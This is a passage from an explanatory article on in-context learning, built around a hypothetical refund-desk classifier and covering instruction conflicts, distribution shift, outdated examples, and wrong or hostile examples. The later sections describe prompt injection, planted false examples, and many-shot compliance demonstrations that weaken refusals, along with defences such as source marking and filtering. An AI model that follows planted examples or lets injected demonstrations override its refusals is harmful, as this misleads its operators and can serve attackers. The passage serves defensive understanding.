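Asking a model in advance what it will do isn't a dependable check either. Before the final question, the researchers asked each model to predict whether it would follow the instruction or the planted answers. The predictions were right 83.5% of the time, but always predicting the planted answers would have been right 73.2% of the time, because the models followed the instruction in only 26.8% of these trials. Llama 3.3 followed the instruction 93% of the time but predicted that it would only 14% of the time. Asking for a prediction also changed the models' behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from following the instruction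 41% of the time to 14%, and GPT-5.2 went from 10% to 33%.

### Hints that the examples don't apply

Somewhat newer models can still follow examples when the surrounding text indicates that they shouldn't. For *When Context Misleads*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) wrote 3,500 prompts, each with a false rule from a field such as physics or history and several worked examples that applied it consistently. They hinted in the wording that the rule was, for instance, one person's private theory, then asked for the real answer in the final question.

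Li and colleagues scored each model by how often it gave the real answer, counting only responses that gave either the real answer or the one the false rule implied. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 55%, and the other five leading models scored between 14% and 45%, with Gemini 3.5 Flash the lowest. The researchers also removed parts of the prompts for a family of base models. Removing the examples raised the score by an average of 30 points, while removing the sentence that stated the false rule raised it by only 8, so the examples evidently had more influence than the statement.

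This is a harder test than a plain conflict, because no prompt contained a statement that the rule was false or an instruction to ignore it. Several worked examples might reasonably suggest that the user wants an answer in the same style. Prompt writers can avoid this ambiguity by stating explicitly which questions the examples apply to. If the company keeps last year's examples in the prompt for their layout, it should say that the labels no longer hold or, better, correct them.

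### One sentence of contrary usage

An instruction about a word's meaning can also lose its effect when a single sentence uses the word differently. In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026) told a model to interpret one word as another, for instance "mouse" as "letter", and then gave it a sentence to complete, such as "She put a stamp on the envelope and mailed the". They tested one model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, without reasoning, on 870 ordered pairs made from 30 words.

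The instruction worked well by itself. On average, it raised the probability of the substitute word, "mouse" in this example, from 0% to 59% and lowered that of the ordinary word from 18% to 2%. Goworek and Dubossarsky then placed another sentence between the instruction and the incomplete sentence. They used real sentences of 8 to 15 words, but shorter ones are enough to illustrate the idea.

| Instruction | Sentence that followed | Change in the word that the instruction favoured |
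|---|---|---|
| "Letter" means mouse | The letter eats crumbs | Almost none |
| "Mouse" means letter | The letter eats crumbs | Reversed |
| "Letter" means mouse | The mouse eats crumbs | Reversed |
| "Mouse" means letter | The mouse eats crumbs | Weakened but not reversed |

In the second row, the sentence uses "letter" for the animal, the opposite of the instructed substitution, and "letter" again became the more likely completion for the thing in the envelope. In a smaller test with a different wording of the instruction, this kind of sentence lowered the favoured word by 36 points and raised the other by 50. In the third row, a normal sentence about a mouse was enough to cancel the instruction. Without an instruction, however, the same sentences hardly changed the completions.

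Goworek and Dubossarsky suggest that the model treats an instruction as evidence about meaning, which later usage can revise. A simpler explanation is contextual entrainment, which raises the probability of words already in the prompt. "Letter" appears in the added sentence in the second row and "mouse" in the third, and in both cases the model switched to that word. Without an instruction, the added word was often a very unlikely completion, so such a boost would matter little. But entrainment doesn't explain the fourth row, where "mouse" appeared in the added sentence and still lost probability. The researchers acknowledge that their experiment can't separate the two explanations.

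The instruction was also slightly ambiguous, because it covered how to interpret a word, while the test measured which word the model would write. A person told to read "mouse" as "letter" might still write "letter" as usual. But the instruction did change what the model wrote until the extra sentence appeared, so the reversal is real, whatever its cause.

Other models may keep following such an instruction more reliably, especially with reasoning, or may never start following it. *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (2025) gave models formal rules that changed the meaning of standard programming symbols, but the models tended to use the usual meanings instead.

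The refund desk could run into both problems if it gave an ordinary word a special meaning, for example by telling the model that "return" covers only requests for money. Customers will still write "return" about parcels, keys and phone calls, contradicting that definition each time. The desk would not need the definition if it plainly described which messages go to staff and included an example of a parcel return labelled "reply".

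## When new inputs differ from the examples

Even when the policy sentence and the six examples agree, a model that does well on messages similar to the examples may fail on messages unlike any of them. Customers will send such messages, and a test that uses only similar ones won't reveal the failures. Messages to the refund desk could differ from the examples in four ways.

| Shift | At the refund desk |
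|---|---|
| Inputs of a new kind | A message in Spanish, or the transcript of a phone call |
| Longer or harder inputs | A 900-word complaint about three orders that asks for a refund in its last line |
| A rule that changes partway | Six examples labelled under the old policy, then three labelled under a new one |
| An unfamiliar task | Messages go to a person if the digits of the order number add up to an even number |

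A new input can differ from the examples, from the model's training data, or from both. A refund request in Spanish is unlike the six examples, but a large language model has probably read many texts like it. With the order-number rule, every new message may look like the examples, but the task is probably new to the model. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022) made the same distinction for small transformers trained on artificial data. These models could learn linear functions from examples under both kinds of difference, but later studies found clear limits.

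### Lines steeper than those in training

Outsiders rarely know exactly what a large language model's training data contained, so researchers also train small transformers on tasks they control. In *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, Naim, Bolte and Asher (2025) listed points on a hidden curve in each prompt and had the model predict the curve's value at a new point. For example, if the curve is a straight line through (0, 3) and (1, 5), its equation is y = 3 + 2x, so its value at x = 0.5 is 4.

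They trained a separate 12-layer transformer for each degree of polynomial from 1 (straight lines) to 6. In training, the points and the coefficients (3 and 2 in this example) lay between −1 and 1. In the main test, the points stayed in that range, but the coefficients came from the wider range −σ to σ. The table shows the results for straight lines next to the error from always answering 0, which is 4σ²/9.

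| σ | Transformer's squared error | Error from always answering 0 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000009 | 0.44 | 0.002% |
| 2 | 0.04 | 1.78 | 2% |
| 3 | 0.62 | 4.00 | 16% |
| 5 | 4.29 | 11.1 | 39% |
| 10 | 27.06 | 44.4 | 61% |

Ordinary least squares, the standard way to fit a line, makes no error in any of these rows because the examples contain no noise. The transformer evidently learned something that works like line-fitting only within its training range. Doubling the range raised the relative error about a thousandfold, and the error grew more slowly beyond that. Even at σ = 10 the model did better than answering 0, so it was still getting some information from the examples.

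Naim and colleagues identify two causes. The first is output saturation. Just before a transformer produces its answer, it rescales the last vector to a standard size, which limits how large the answer can be. Beyond the training range, the answers level off at fixed values whatever the examples show. This limit can't be the whole explanation, because when the researchers trained a model without the rescaling, its error at σ = 10 was 35.98, even higher than before.

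The second proposed cause is that attention narrows to a few examples. The researchers measured this with an effective context size:

effective context size = 1 / (sum of the squared attention shares)

This measure of how widely attention is spread equals 40 when attention is even across 40 positions, and about 1.85 when three positions receive shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. When the new point came from a range nine times as wide as in training, the first layer's average fell to about 1.8, so that layer was using very little of the prompt. Spreading attention more evenly didn't fix the errors, either in a trained model or in models trained that way from the start. Four other attention designs also failed. Narrow attention accompanies the failure and may contribute to it, but these tests don't show that it is the cause.

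Demir and Doğan (2025), in *Optimal Attention Temperature Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning under Distribution Shift*, describe a case where adjusting attention does help. The temperature τ divides the attention scores before they become shares, so a higher value spreads attention more evenly. For a simplified transformer with one attention layer, they show that the error on new linear tasks has the form

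error = P/τ² − Q/τ + R

where R is the error from always answering 0, and P and Q depend on the model and the shift. The best temperature is 2P/Q. With the invented values P = 2, Q = 2 and R = 1, a temperature of 1 gives an error of 1, no better than answering 0, while a temperature of 2 halves it. They also report gains for GPT-2 and Llama-2-7B on questions with noisy examples. The two studies are compatible, because this method calculates the temperature for a particular shift in a much simpler model. A company seldom knows the shift in advance, and usually can't change the attention of a model that it rents.

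### How varied the training tasks must be

A wider range of training tasks can lead a model to a more general method. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on tasks in which the answer is a weighted sum of ten numbers. The weights can be pictured as an arrow of length 1 in ten-dimensional space. The researchers trained each model only on tasks whose arrows lay within a set angle of a fixed direction. The angle varied across models from 15° to 180°, which covers every direction. They tested each model on tasks with arrows in all directions, with 50 examples per prompt.

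Models trained on ranges narrower than about 120° did well inside the range and worse outside it. Models trained on ranges of about 120° or more did almost equally well in every direction, including nearly opposite the centre of the training range. When the examples contained noise, this change happened at about 135°.

These angles understate how much the training data covered. In ten dimensions, most directions are nearly perpendicular to any given one, so a range of 120° contains about 94% of all directions, and 135° about 99%. The missing tasks were still far from the training data, since the exactly opposite direction is 60° from the nearest one in a 120° range. Models trained on a 45° range, which contains less than 1% of all directions, provide stronger evidence of generalisation. They did better on nearly opposite tasks than they would have by choosing the closest task in their range,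 which an ideal Bayesian learner that gave no probability to tasks outside the range could not do.

With few examples, though, the narrow models beat ordinary least squares on tasks inside their range, because training had correctly narrowed the likely answers. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (Azizian and Hasan, 2025) describes a related trade-off. Training data with more extreme tasks makes it easier for a model to pick out the right task after a shift, but harms generalisation, especially when there is little data.

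Goddard and colleagues also varied the number of distinct training tasks from 4 to 2,048, training 480 models. Models trained on too few tasks learned those but couldn't handle new ones. Models trained on many similar tasks could handle new ones within the training range. Models generalised beyond that range only when the training tasks were both numerous and varied. *A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models* (2026) proves that error stays limited when the distribution of new tasks is close to the training distribution. This doesn't guarantee low error on a task as unusual as the order-number rule.

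### Examples from before a change of policy

If the company changes its policy and adds new examples without deleting the old ones, the model has to work out which are current. Rød, Streit and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Sticks*, studied a simple version of this problem. Their small transformers first saw up to 20 examples of a linear function of two numbers and then up to 20 of a quadratic one:

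linear: y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

quadratic: y = (w₁x₁² + w₂x₂²)/√3

The models then had to predict a new value of the quadratic function. With more than two quadratic examples and no linear ones, the error was almost always close to zero. Putting linear examples first generally raised the error, and adding more of them raised it further. More quadratic examples lowered it again, but each helped less than the one before. The pattern was similar when the quadratic examples came first.

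Recovery also depended on the order of training. Models trained first on linear functions and then only on quadratic ones adapted fastest when the examples switched to quadratic, but did much worse when they switched to linear. Part of their quick recovery may therefore come from a bias toward the kind of function they were trained on last. Models trained on a random mixture recovered least.

None of the training sequences contained a switch, so the models had no chance to learn how to handle one. A calculation for the refund desk shows how much this could matter. Suppose the two policies disagree on every message in six old examples and three new ones, and each label is right 95% of the time. A learner that starts with no preference and assumes a single policy throughout the prompt favours the old one by 19⁶/19³, or 6,859 to 1. If the learner instead starts by giving a 1% chance to a change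 of policy after the sixth example, and a 99% chance to the old policy throughout, the three new labels are enough to make it favour a change by 19³ × 0.01/0.99, or about 69 to 1.

Language models have read plenty of text in which rules change, but they may still miss a change in a prompt. In the Wisconsin card-sorting test, the player matches cards by colour, shape or number and learns only from feedback when the rule has changed. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), a survey, cites a 2024 experiment in which GPT-3.5 Turbo was right only 25.1% of the time after the rule switched from colour to shape. Guessing would score about the same if the experiment used the usual four choice cards. The model is now very old, so the result provides little evidence about current ones.

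Earlier text can interfere even when no rule changes. Rød and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Coleman and others in which a 13-billion-parameter model answered questions about short stories. Its accuracy fell from 100% with one story in the prompt to about 75% with eight. Summarising the older stories didn't prevent the decline, but removing them could. This is another reason to delete or relabel examples from an old policy.

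### New tasks made of familiar steps

The order-number rule is unusual, but it combines familiar steps. A model can find the order number, add its digits and check whether the sum is even. For order 4471, the sum is 16, so the message goes to a person.

Tong and colleagues explain why splitting up a task can help. In their Bayesian account, a task that had no place in training has a prior probability of zero, and no number of examples can raise it. But a model can still complete the task if a plan divides it into steps that training did cover. The error of the whole is then at most the sum of the errors of the steps:

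total error ≤ Σ (βₖe^(−αₖN) + εₖ)

N is the number of examples, each showing all the intermediate results. For step k, αₖ measures how quickly the examples identify the step, βₖ measures its initial difficulty, and εₖ is the error caused by the model departing from the Bayesian ideal. More examples shrink only the first term. If three steps each have an error of 1%, the total error is at most 3%, but if one of them has an error of 30%, the limit is 32%.

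In one experiment, researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B further on six-digit addition and then asked it to do seven-digit addition. One plan for solving these problems used only operations the model had been trained on, with 10,000 examples of each. To add 3,482,915 and 1,264,073, for example, the model could add the first six digits of each number to get 474,698, multiply by 10, and then add the sum of the last digits, 8, to reach 4,746,988. The other plan included seven-digit additions, which the model hadn't been trained on, and did worse than asking for the answer directly. The comparison shows that a plan needs steps the model can do, but not that splitting up a task helps by itself.

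Tong and colleagues also tested unfamiliar notation, using Qwen3-235B and a three-digit addition problem. The examples always gave correct sums, but some prompts replaced "+" with "×" in every example, and others switched between "×", "/" and "–". When the wrong symbol stayed the same, the probabilities of the correct digits changed a lot as the first examples were added and then settled. When the symbols varied, the probabilities still jumped with close to 50 examples in the prompt. The test used a single problem and measured stability, not accuracy, but it supports the earlier advice to use one set of terms throughout a prompt.

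### Sentences that separate structure from word order

Tests on language models are better evidence for the refund desk than tests on small transformers trained on numbers, which have no knowledge of language or of the world. Mueller, Webson and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly*, gave ten models eight examples of turning statements into questions. In every example, moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main one to the front gave the right answer. The shifted test used sentences such as "The cats that have eaten haven't slept", where moving the main auxiliary gives the correct question, "Haven't the cats that have eaten slept?", and moving the first gives "Have the cats that eaten haven't slept?"

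Most models did well on new sentences that resembled the examples, but their accuracy on sentences that differed from the examples varied widely. Model size didn't fully explain the variation, and models trained on more code tended to do better. Adding written reasoning to the examples often raised accuracy on the similar sentences but not on the different ones, so a company that compared prompts only on similar sentences could have picked the wrong one.

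They also tested whether models could tell if one sentence follows from another. The examples came from a general dataset and the queries from HANS, which is designed to expose shortcuts. For example, "The lawyer near the judge slept" contains the words "the judge slept" but doesn't imply that the judge slept. The table gives accuracy for some of the models.

| Model | Follows, no reasoning | Follows, with reasoning | Doesn't follow, no reasoning | Doesn't follow, with reasoning |
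|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-002) | 72% | 97% | 91% | 57% |
| GPT-4 | 97% | 97% | 64% | 58% |
| Llama 2 70B | 94% | 98% | 68% | 51% |
| CodeLlama 34B | 89% | 68% | 69% | 79% |

Most models answered "follows" more often when they wrote out their reasoning, whether or not it was right. Mueller and colleagues take this as a sign of greater reliance on shortcuts, but a general lean towards "follows" would also raise the first score and lower the second. Adding pairs that share few words, and in which the second sentence also doesn't follow, would separate the two explanations. The reasoning here imitated hand-written examples, so it differs from the trained reasoning modes of later models.

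### Shifts of increasing size

de Wynter (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, measured how accuracy changes as queries move further from the examples. The study used nine tasks, such as deciding whether a string of digits has an even number of zeros or whether a list of moves leads out of a maze. Four models, including GPT-4o, received up to 100 examples and then answered queries from five test sets at increasing distances from the examples. What changed depended on the task. In the mazes, for instance, it could be their size.

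More examples improved accuracy, which peaked on average at 50 to 100 examples, but didn't remove the effect of the shift. Prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning gave the best average result on four tasks and were also the most sensitive to distance. The average slope of their accuracy against distance was −1.4, compared with −0.4 for prompts that contained only examples.

The paper does not state the unit of these slopes. If they are percentage points per test set, reasoning prompts lost about 6 points between the nearest set and the furthest. If they are points per unit of distance, the loss was about 1 point. Either way, the average effect was much milder than the collapse that Naim and colleagues found, though it varied greatly between tasks and models.

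Performance on one task was also a poor predictor of performance on another. The best average accuracy was 94% for finding a fixed pattern in a string and 63% for checking a path through a maze, although in theory the same simple kind of machine can do both. De Wynter did not test models with a built-in reasoning mode, but expects them to do better and still have trouble when inputs differ from the examples.

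### Current models and unfamiliar languages

Tests on models from 2026 suggest that an unfamiliar task can still make performance drop sharply. *EsoLang-Bench* (2026) gave five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 80 programming problems. The top models solved all of them in Python and JavaScript. In deliberately obscure programming languages, the best score across all models and five prompting methods was 11.2%. The problems were the same, so their difficulty can't explain the gap, but unfamiliarity may not be the only cause, because some of these languages are awkward to program in even for someone who knows them.

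Tools may help models with unfamiliar tasks. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (2026) describes agents that handle such languages by metaprogramming, or writing programs that write the required code, which is another way to replace an unfamiliar task with a familiar one. A model limited to one-word answers can't do this, so at the refund desk ordinary software should handle a step like adding up the digits of an order number.

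Learning a new pattern from a prompt is also easier for a language model than using it. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) found that models had difficulty applying a pattern they had learned from the prompt, and that a longer prompt did not help.

*Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026) notes a common observation that models solve small versions of a task but struggle with larger ones. It addresses this by training models to work inside software that lets them hand parts of a task to further copies of a model. Training on one task can also help with another. In *Extrapolation by Association* (2025), transformers trained on long inputs for one task became able to handle long inputs in a related task, where they had trained only on short ones. The refund desk can't retrain its model, but it can have the model list each request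 in a long complaint and then label them one at a time.

### What carries over from small networks

The exact thresholds don't apply to customer messages, which have no counterpart to the 120° range or the steep rise in error at σ = 2. Rød and colleagues also warn against applying their measurements to leading language models. Output saturation is unlikely to affect the refund desk, because it matters when the right answer is a number larger than the network can produce, and a language model only has to rank "person" above "reply". It could matter more to a business that uses small purpose-trained transformers to predict sales or prices from tables.

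Narrowing attention could affect any transformer, but none of these studies showed that it causes language models to fail on shifted messages. The evidence better supports two broader conclusions. First, good results on queries like the examples don't show that a model has learned the general rule. The polynomial experiments and the tests of syntax both found models that did well on such queries and badly on others. Second, the effects of task variety in small networks and of computer code in language models suggest that what a model can do beyond its examples depends heavily on its training.

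### Building a shifted test set

The company needs at least two sets of labelled messages, following the design that Mueller and colleagues used. A matched set contains new messages like the six examples and tests whether the model can do the task. A shifted set contains messages that differ from the examples in one known way. If the company suspects that the model is using a shortcut, the shifted messages should be ones for which the shortcut and the policy give different labels.

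The most informative shifted messages are altered copies of the matched ones. The company could translate each message into Spanish, or add several paragraphs about an earlier order, and check that the correct label stays the same. It should make these changes separately, because if the model mislabels a long Spanish message, the company can't tell whether the length or the language caused the error. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* likewise recommends that programming tests vary unfamiliar notation, difficulty, length and access to tools independently.

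Testing several sizes of shift is more informative than testing one. Versions of the same messages with 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800 words could show whether accuracy declines steadily or drops suddenly, and so at what length to start sending messages straight to staff. The company should report results for the two labels separately and also run every set without the examples, which would show whether the English examples make the model less accurate on Spanish messages.

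Pairs also make a small drop in accuracy easier to detect. Suppose a model correctly labels 192 of 200 matched messages and 182 of their longer versions. If 12 messages went from right to wrong and 2 from wrong to right, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance only about 1.3% of the time. The same scores on two unrelated sets of 200 messages would be much weaker evidence of a drop.

A test for a change of policy needs a different design. The company could put zero, three, six or twelve old examples before one, three or six new ones, then ask about messages that would get different labels under the two policies. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) varies the card-sorting test by controlling whether the first card after a change, or every later one, fits more than one rule. Similarly, the company could make its first new example one that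 would get the same label under both policies, and count how many more examples the model needs before it follows the new policy.

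## Examples that are wrong or hostile

Some examples in a prompt may have been wrong from the start, unlike labels from an old policy, which were right when the company wrote them. A clerk may label a refund request "reply" by mistake, software that collects past cases may store one of the model's own errors, and a customer may paste invented examples into a message.

### Whose examples the model is reading

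A model receives a prompt as a single sequence of tokens. The developer's examples, a passage retrieved from a file and the model's own earlier answers differ only in their content, their position and the markers that label each part as coming from the developer, the user, a tool or the assistant. However, *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that a text's style affects a model's internal representation of where the text came from more than the marker does.

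*Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) reports that 12 of 25 chat models had no internal sign of which message was their own. But in *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026), a "yes" or "no" placed in the model's own turn still shifted its answer to a different question.

How a model should treat a bad example depends on its source. If a clerk made a mistake, the model should follow the majority of examples, which are correct. If an outsider planted the example, it may be meant to change how the model handles one kind of message, and the model should give it no weight. Examples meant to weaken safety training may all be consistent with each other, which leaves no correct majority to follow. They show an assistant doing what its training taught it to refuse, and a model should keep refusing however many the prompt contains.

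### One wrong example among eight

A single error can do a lot of damage when the examples are the model's only source for the rule. Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026) tested four models on two such tasks in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*. In one, the model had to work out which arithmetic operation the examples used, and in the other, what invented words meant. Without examples, the models could only guess. The researchers then changed the answer in one example to fit a different rule.

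Accuracy fell by 16 percentage points on average, and by up to 58 points on the arithmetic task. The losses persisted with eight examples, seven of them correct. With those eight examples, an ideal learner that gave each label a 95% chance of being right would still have favoured the right rule by odds of 19⁶, or about 47 million, to 1.

When the changed example turned a right answer into a wrong one on the arithmetic task, the wrong answer was often the result of the false operation (81% of cases for Qwen3-4B and 71% for Llama-3.2-3B). The models had evidently picked up the false rule from one example. Jiao and colleagues could detect both the correct rule and the false one in the models' middle layers, before the final answer formed. Switching off five to ten attention heads that responded strongly to the error improved accuracy by at most a relative 11%, so those heads account for only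 part of the problem.

The models had between 0.6 and 8 billion weights, and wrong examples may affect larger models less. The effect also depends on the task. Min and colleagues found that random labels lowered scores by only a few points, but those models could draw on their training for familiar tasks such as judging reviews. At the refund desk, one wrong label would probably do much more harm under the relabelled policy than under the original one, because the original agrees with the model's default.

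Training can make a model more tolerant of errors in its examples. In *Investigation into In-Context Learning Capabilities of Transformers* (2026), transformers were trained on a simple two-label task with wrong labels present throughout training. They still labelled all new inputs correctly when 20% of the labels in their prompts were wrong, and generalised well even at 40%. *Context Parametrization with Compositional Adapters* (2025) instead converts the examples into small sets of extra weights. With two or four of 16 examples mislabelled, this method lost less accuracy than ordinary prompting.

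Planted errors can also lower accuracy. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) describes an early attack that lowered it by up to 10% on models including GPT-4. An attack aimed at a single kind of message, such as complaints about toasters, would be harder to notice because it would barely change average accuracy.

### Mistakes that stay in the conversation

An uncorrected wrong answer in the prompt can also make a model less accurate. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) gave models a question along with a wrong answer, presented either as the user's suggestion or as the model's own earlier response. For GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, accuracy on 43 problems about shapes fell by an average of 39% with the user's suggestion and 37% with the supposed earlier mistakes.

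Unlike ordinary demonstrations, these prompts give a wrong answer to the same question that the model has to answer. After ten repetitions of a wrong answer to a multiple-choice science question, that answer made up between 75% and 99% of the errors of seven smaller models. Picking at random among the three wrong options would match it a third of the time. A person who heard the same question again might instead suspect that the first answer was wrong.

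Text presented as the model's own could be more persuasive than the user's opinion. On controversial claims, the three larger models switched sides in 28% of responses when the opposite view appeared as the model's earlier answer, compared with 18% when it appeared as the user's view. The models had not written those earlier answers.

Stronger reasoning models resist wrong drafts much better. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models failed solutions to a problem and told them to check each one before solving the problem again. The table shows accuracy for some of these models on 21 problems from a 2025 mathematics tournament.

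| Model | No draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.4% | 99.4% | 98.2% |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 84.8% | 85.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61.0% | 48.5% | 49.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 49.7% | 36.9% | 41.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 58.6% | 20.5% | 24.7% |

Open models still lost accuracy on most tasks when they were told that a draft was wrong and warned not to copy it. In a number puzzle, their new solutions were closer in structure to the failed draft than solutions written without it. An example of what not to do may therefore push a weaker model towards copying it, even when the example is clearly marked as wrong.

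Errors early in a long task can also lead to errors in later steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that models became less accurate in later steps as their history contained more mistakes, and that using a larger model did not fix this in models without a reasoning mode. A company that reuses past answers as examples should therefore have someone check them first.

### What models infer from harmful and harmless examples

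Many examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests can weaken a model's refusals, and the effect grows predictably with the number of examples, as the log-odds curve for personas would suggest. *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?* (Dai and Patel, 2026) studies what models infer from such examples. A model might learn that the assistant complies with every request, in which case helpful answers to harmless requests would weaken its refusals as much as answers to harmful ones. Only the harmful examples might matter, because the model already helps with harmless requests. Or both kinds might matter, but in different ways.

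The researchers gave four models up to 128 examples as earlier turns of a conversation, varied the mix of examples, and tested the models on 1,404 harmful requests. A separate classifier identified refusals, and every other response counted as compliance. The compliance rates therefore don't measure how useful the answers would have been to someone with bad intentions.

Harmful and harmless examples were not interchangeable. With the total number fixed, compliance generally rose with the harmful share in three models, and the fourth, GPT-OSS-20B, changed little. To separate the two effects, Dai and Patel fitted this formula:

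log-odds of complying = β₀ + β₁ ln(harmful examples + 1) + β₂ ln(harmless examples + 1)

If β₂ is negative, harmless examples make the model refuse more. Going from 0 to 32 harmless examples multiplies the odds of complying by 33 to the power β₂, which the table gives for each model. The last column shows how much more often the model complied when 32 harmful examples came after 32 harmless ones instead of before.

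| Model | Compliance with no examples | Odds multiplied by, with 32 harmless examples | Gain when harmful examples came last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 22.4% | 0.50 | 35 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.8% | 0.54 | 19 points |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 15.7% | 0.96 (not significant) | 13 points |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 10.3% | 1.12 | No meaningful change |

Harmless examples made Gemma and Llama less likely to comply with harmful requests, made no significant difference in OLMo, and made GPT-OSS slightly more likely to comply. The general pattern held whether the harmless examples were everyday requests, requests that only sounded dangerous, or harmless versions of the harmful ones. This suggests the models responded to whether a request was actually harmful, and not just to its topic or wording.

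Dai and Patel suggest that harmless examples, which show ordinary helpful answers, reinforce Gemma's and Llama's usual role as a helpful and harmless assistant. With 16 harmful and 48 harmless examples, Llama complied with harmful requests about 10 percentage points less often than with no examples. Diluting the harmful examples could at most have returned compliance to its level without examples, so the harmless ones must have strengthened Llama's refusals.

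The order results show a recency effect in the three susceptible models. Harmful examples in the middle of the prompt had about as little effect as those at the start, so the effect depended on whether any were close to the new request.

The researchers also compared OLMo at three stages of post-training. When it had been trained only on written responses, 32 harmless examples in the prompt multiplied the odds of harmful compliance by 1.38. General helpfulness and willingness to help with harm still seemed to be linked at this stage. The effect was no longer detectable after training on preferences between responses, or after a final stage of reinforcement learning, which also lowered compliance overall. Camassa and Shiller found that preference training also made OLMo better at following an instruction when answers in the prompt contradicted it. Both results come from one family of models,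 and other developers' training may work differently.

A model can copy the format of the examples and still refuse a request, so a response in that format doesn't show that the model has given up its usual limits. When every answer in the examples began with the same neutral word, Llama began 87% of its refusals with that word too. Gemma almost never began a refusal that way, although it sometimes copied the format when it complied. If a company uses a model that behaves like Gemma, its software may receive refusals in a form it can't read.

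### Training against hostile text

Developers can train a model on prompts that contain attacks and reward it for continuing with the legitimate task. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports this kind of training against an automated attacker. Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks hidden in outside content such as web pages, up from 96.23%. It scored 99.99% on tests in which a user tried to override instructions from the developer or the system.

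The first figure still means that about one attempt in 480 succeeds. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 100 of them would have a 19% chance of succeeding at least once. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 withstood the attacks in all 129 browser scenarios in one test. If those scenarios were a random sample of possible ones, that result would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 2.3%. In a different test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded in 2.0% of cases after 15 attempts.

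These tests cover hostile instructions. A false example need not contain an instruction, and a message with the wrong label may look just like one with the right label. A model could therefore score close to 100% on them and still adopt a false rule from one bad example among eight.

Nam and colleagues addressed that problem more directly by training small models on questions that followed mistakes earlier in the conversation. When three mistakes preceded a science question, Gemma-2-2B scored 88% with this training and 71% with the same kind of training without mistakes. But on a broader test with a wrong suggestion from the user, Qwen3-4B scored 56.5% with the training and 60.3% without it. The training also didn't reliably help models correct their own real mistakes over several attempts.

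Greater resistance can also make a model less useful. When OpenAI trained GPT-5 Mini to follow higher-ranking instructions, its score on conflicts between system and user instructions rose from 0.84 to 0.95. Its science and mathematics results stayed about the same, but its win rate in chat against an older model fell from 0.71 to 0.66. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than its predecessor, but also refused more legitimate ones. By contrast, Claude Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics in Anthropic's tests, but gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models.

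None of these figures shows whether a model that resists false examples also ignores legitimate ones, which matters most to someone who specifies behaviour by example. The refund desk's relabelled policy contradicts the model's default, and so do an attacker's examples. A model trained to give less weight to all such examples would resist the attacker but might also ignore the company's policy. Developers would need to test legitimate but unusual policies alongside false ones.

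### Marking and filtering

Marking the source of text can help a model tell the two cases apart. The company can put its own examples in the system prompt and the customer's message in the user's turn, and state in the prompt that labels inside a message are part of the message and never examples to follow. This protects against customers who paste in false examples, if the model follows the markers. Astra's results suggest that training can make models do so far more reliably than one would expect from their internal representations. Marking doesn't protect against a clerk's error, because the error has the company's full authority. It also gives legitimate users somewhat less flexibility, since a customer or employee can't change the policy by supplying good examples in a message.

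Filtering out doubtful examples before the model reads them can catch both honest mistakes and planted errors. However, the most useful examples may look like errors. A filter that compares each label with those of similar messages could remove "Is the $30 gift card valid in December?", labelled "reply", because most messages that mention a sum go to a person. Yet that example is useful because it shows that mentioning a sum is not enough reason to send a message to a person. Having a person check flagged examples is safer than deleting them automatically.

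Filtering also can't always repair a prompt. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues had models rewrite or filter wrong drafts, and separately trained them to start over after rejecting one. Both methods helped, but neither fully restored the accuracy the models had without drafts. Filters that screen whole topics can catch harmless prompts too. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) that a very broad range of biology questions sent users of Fable 5 to a weaker model. A laboratory that used harmless biological examples to specify a filing task could run into the same restriction.

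A company with plenty of examples can also limit the damage from an error it misses. It could divide 24 examples into three prompts of eight and take the majority label for each message. One bad example can then affect only one of the three labels, and the majority label is still right if the other two prompts produce the right one. This takes three runs per message, and each prompt has fewer examples to convey an unusual policy. Staff can review the messages on which the prompts disagree and check whether a bad example caused the disagreement.

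## Examples in the prompt compared with fine-tuning

A company with plenty of checked examples can fine-tune the model on them instead of putting them in the prompt. For each message, the training program changes the weights slightly to make the right label more probable, and it usually goes through the whole set several times. The fine-tuned model then needs no examples in its prompt. But if one label turns out to be wrong, the company may have to train the model again, whereas it could simply delete the example from a prompt.

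### What a fair comparison holds equal

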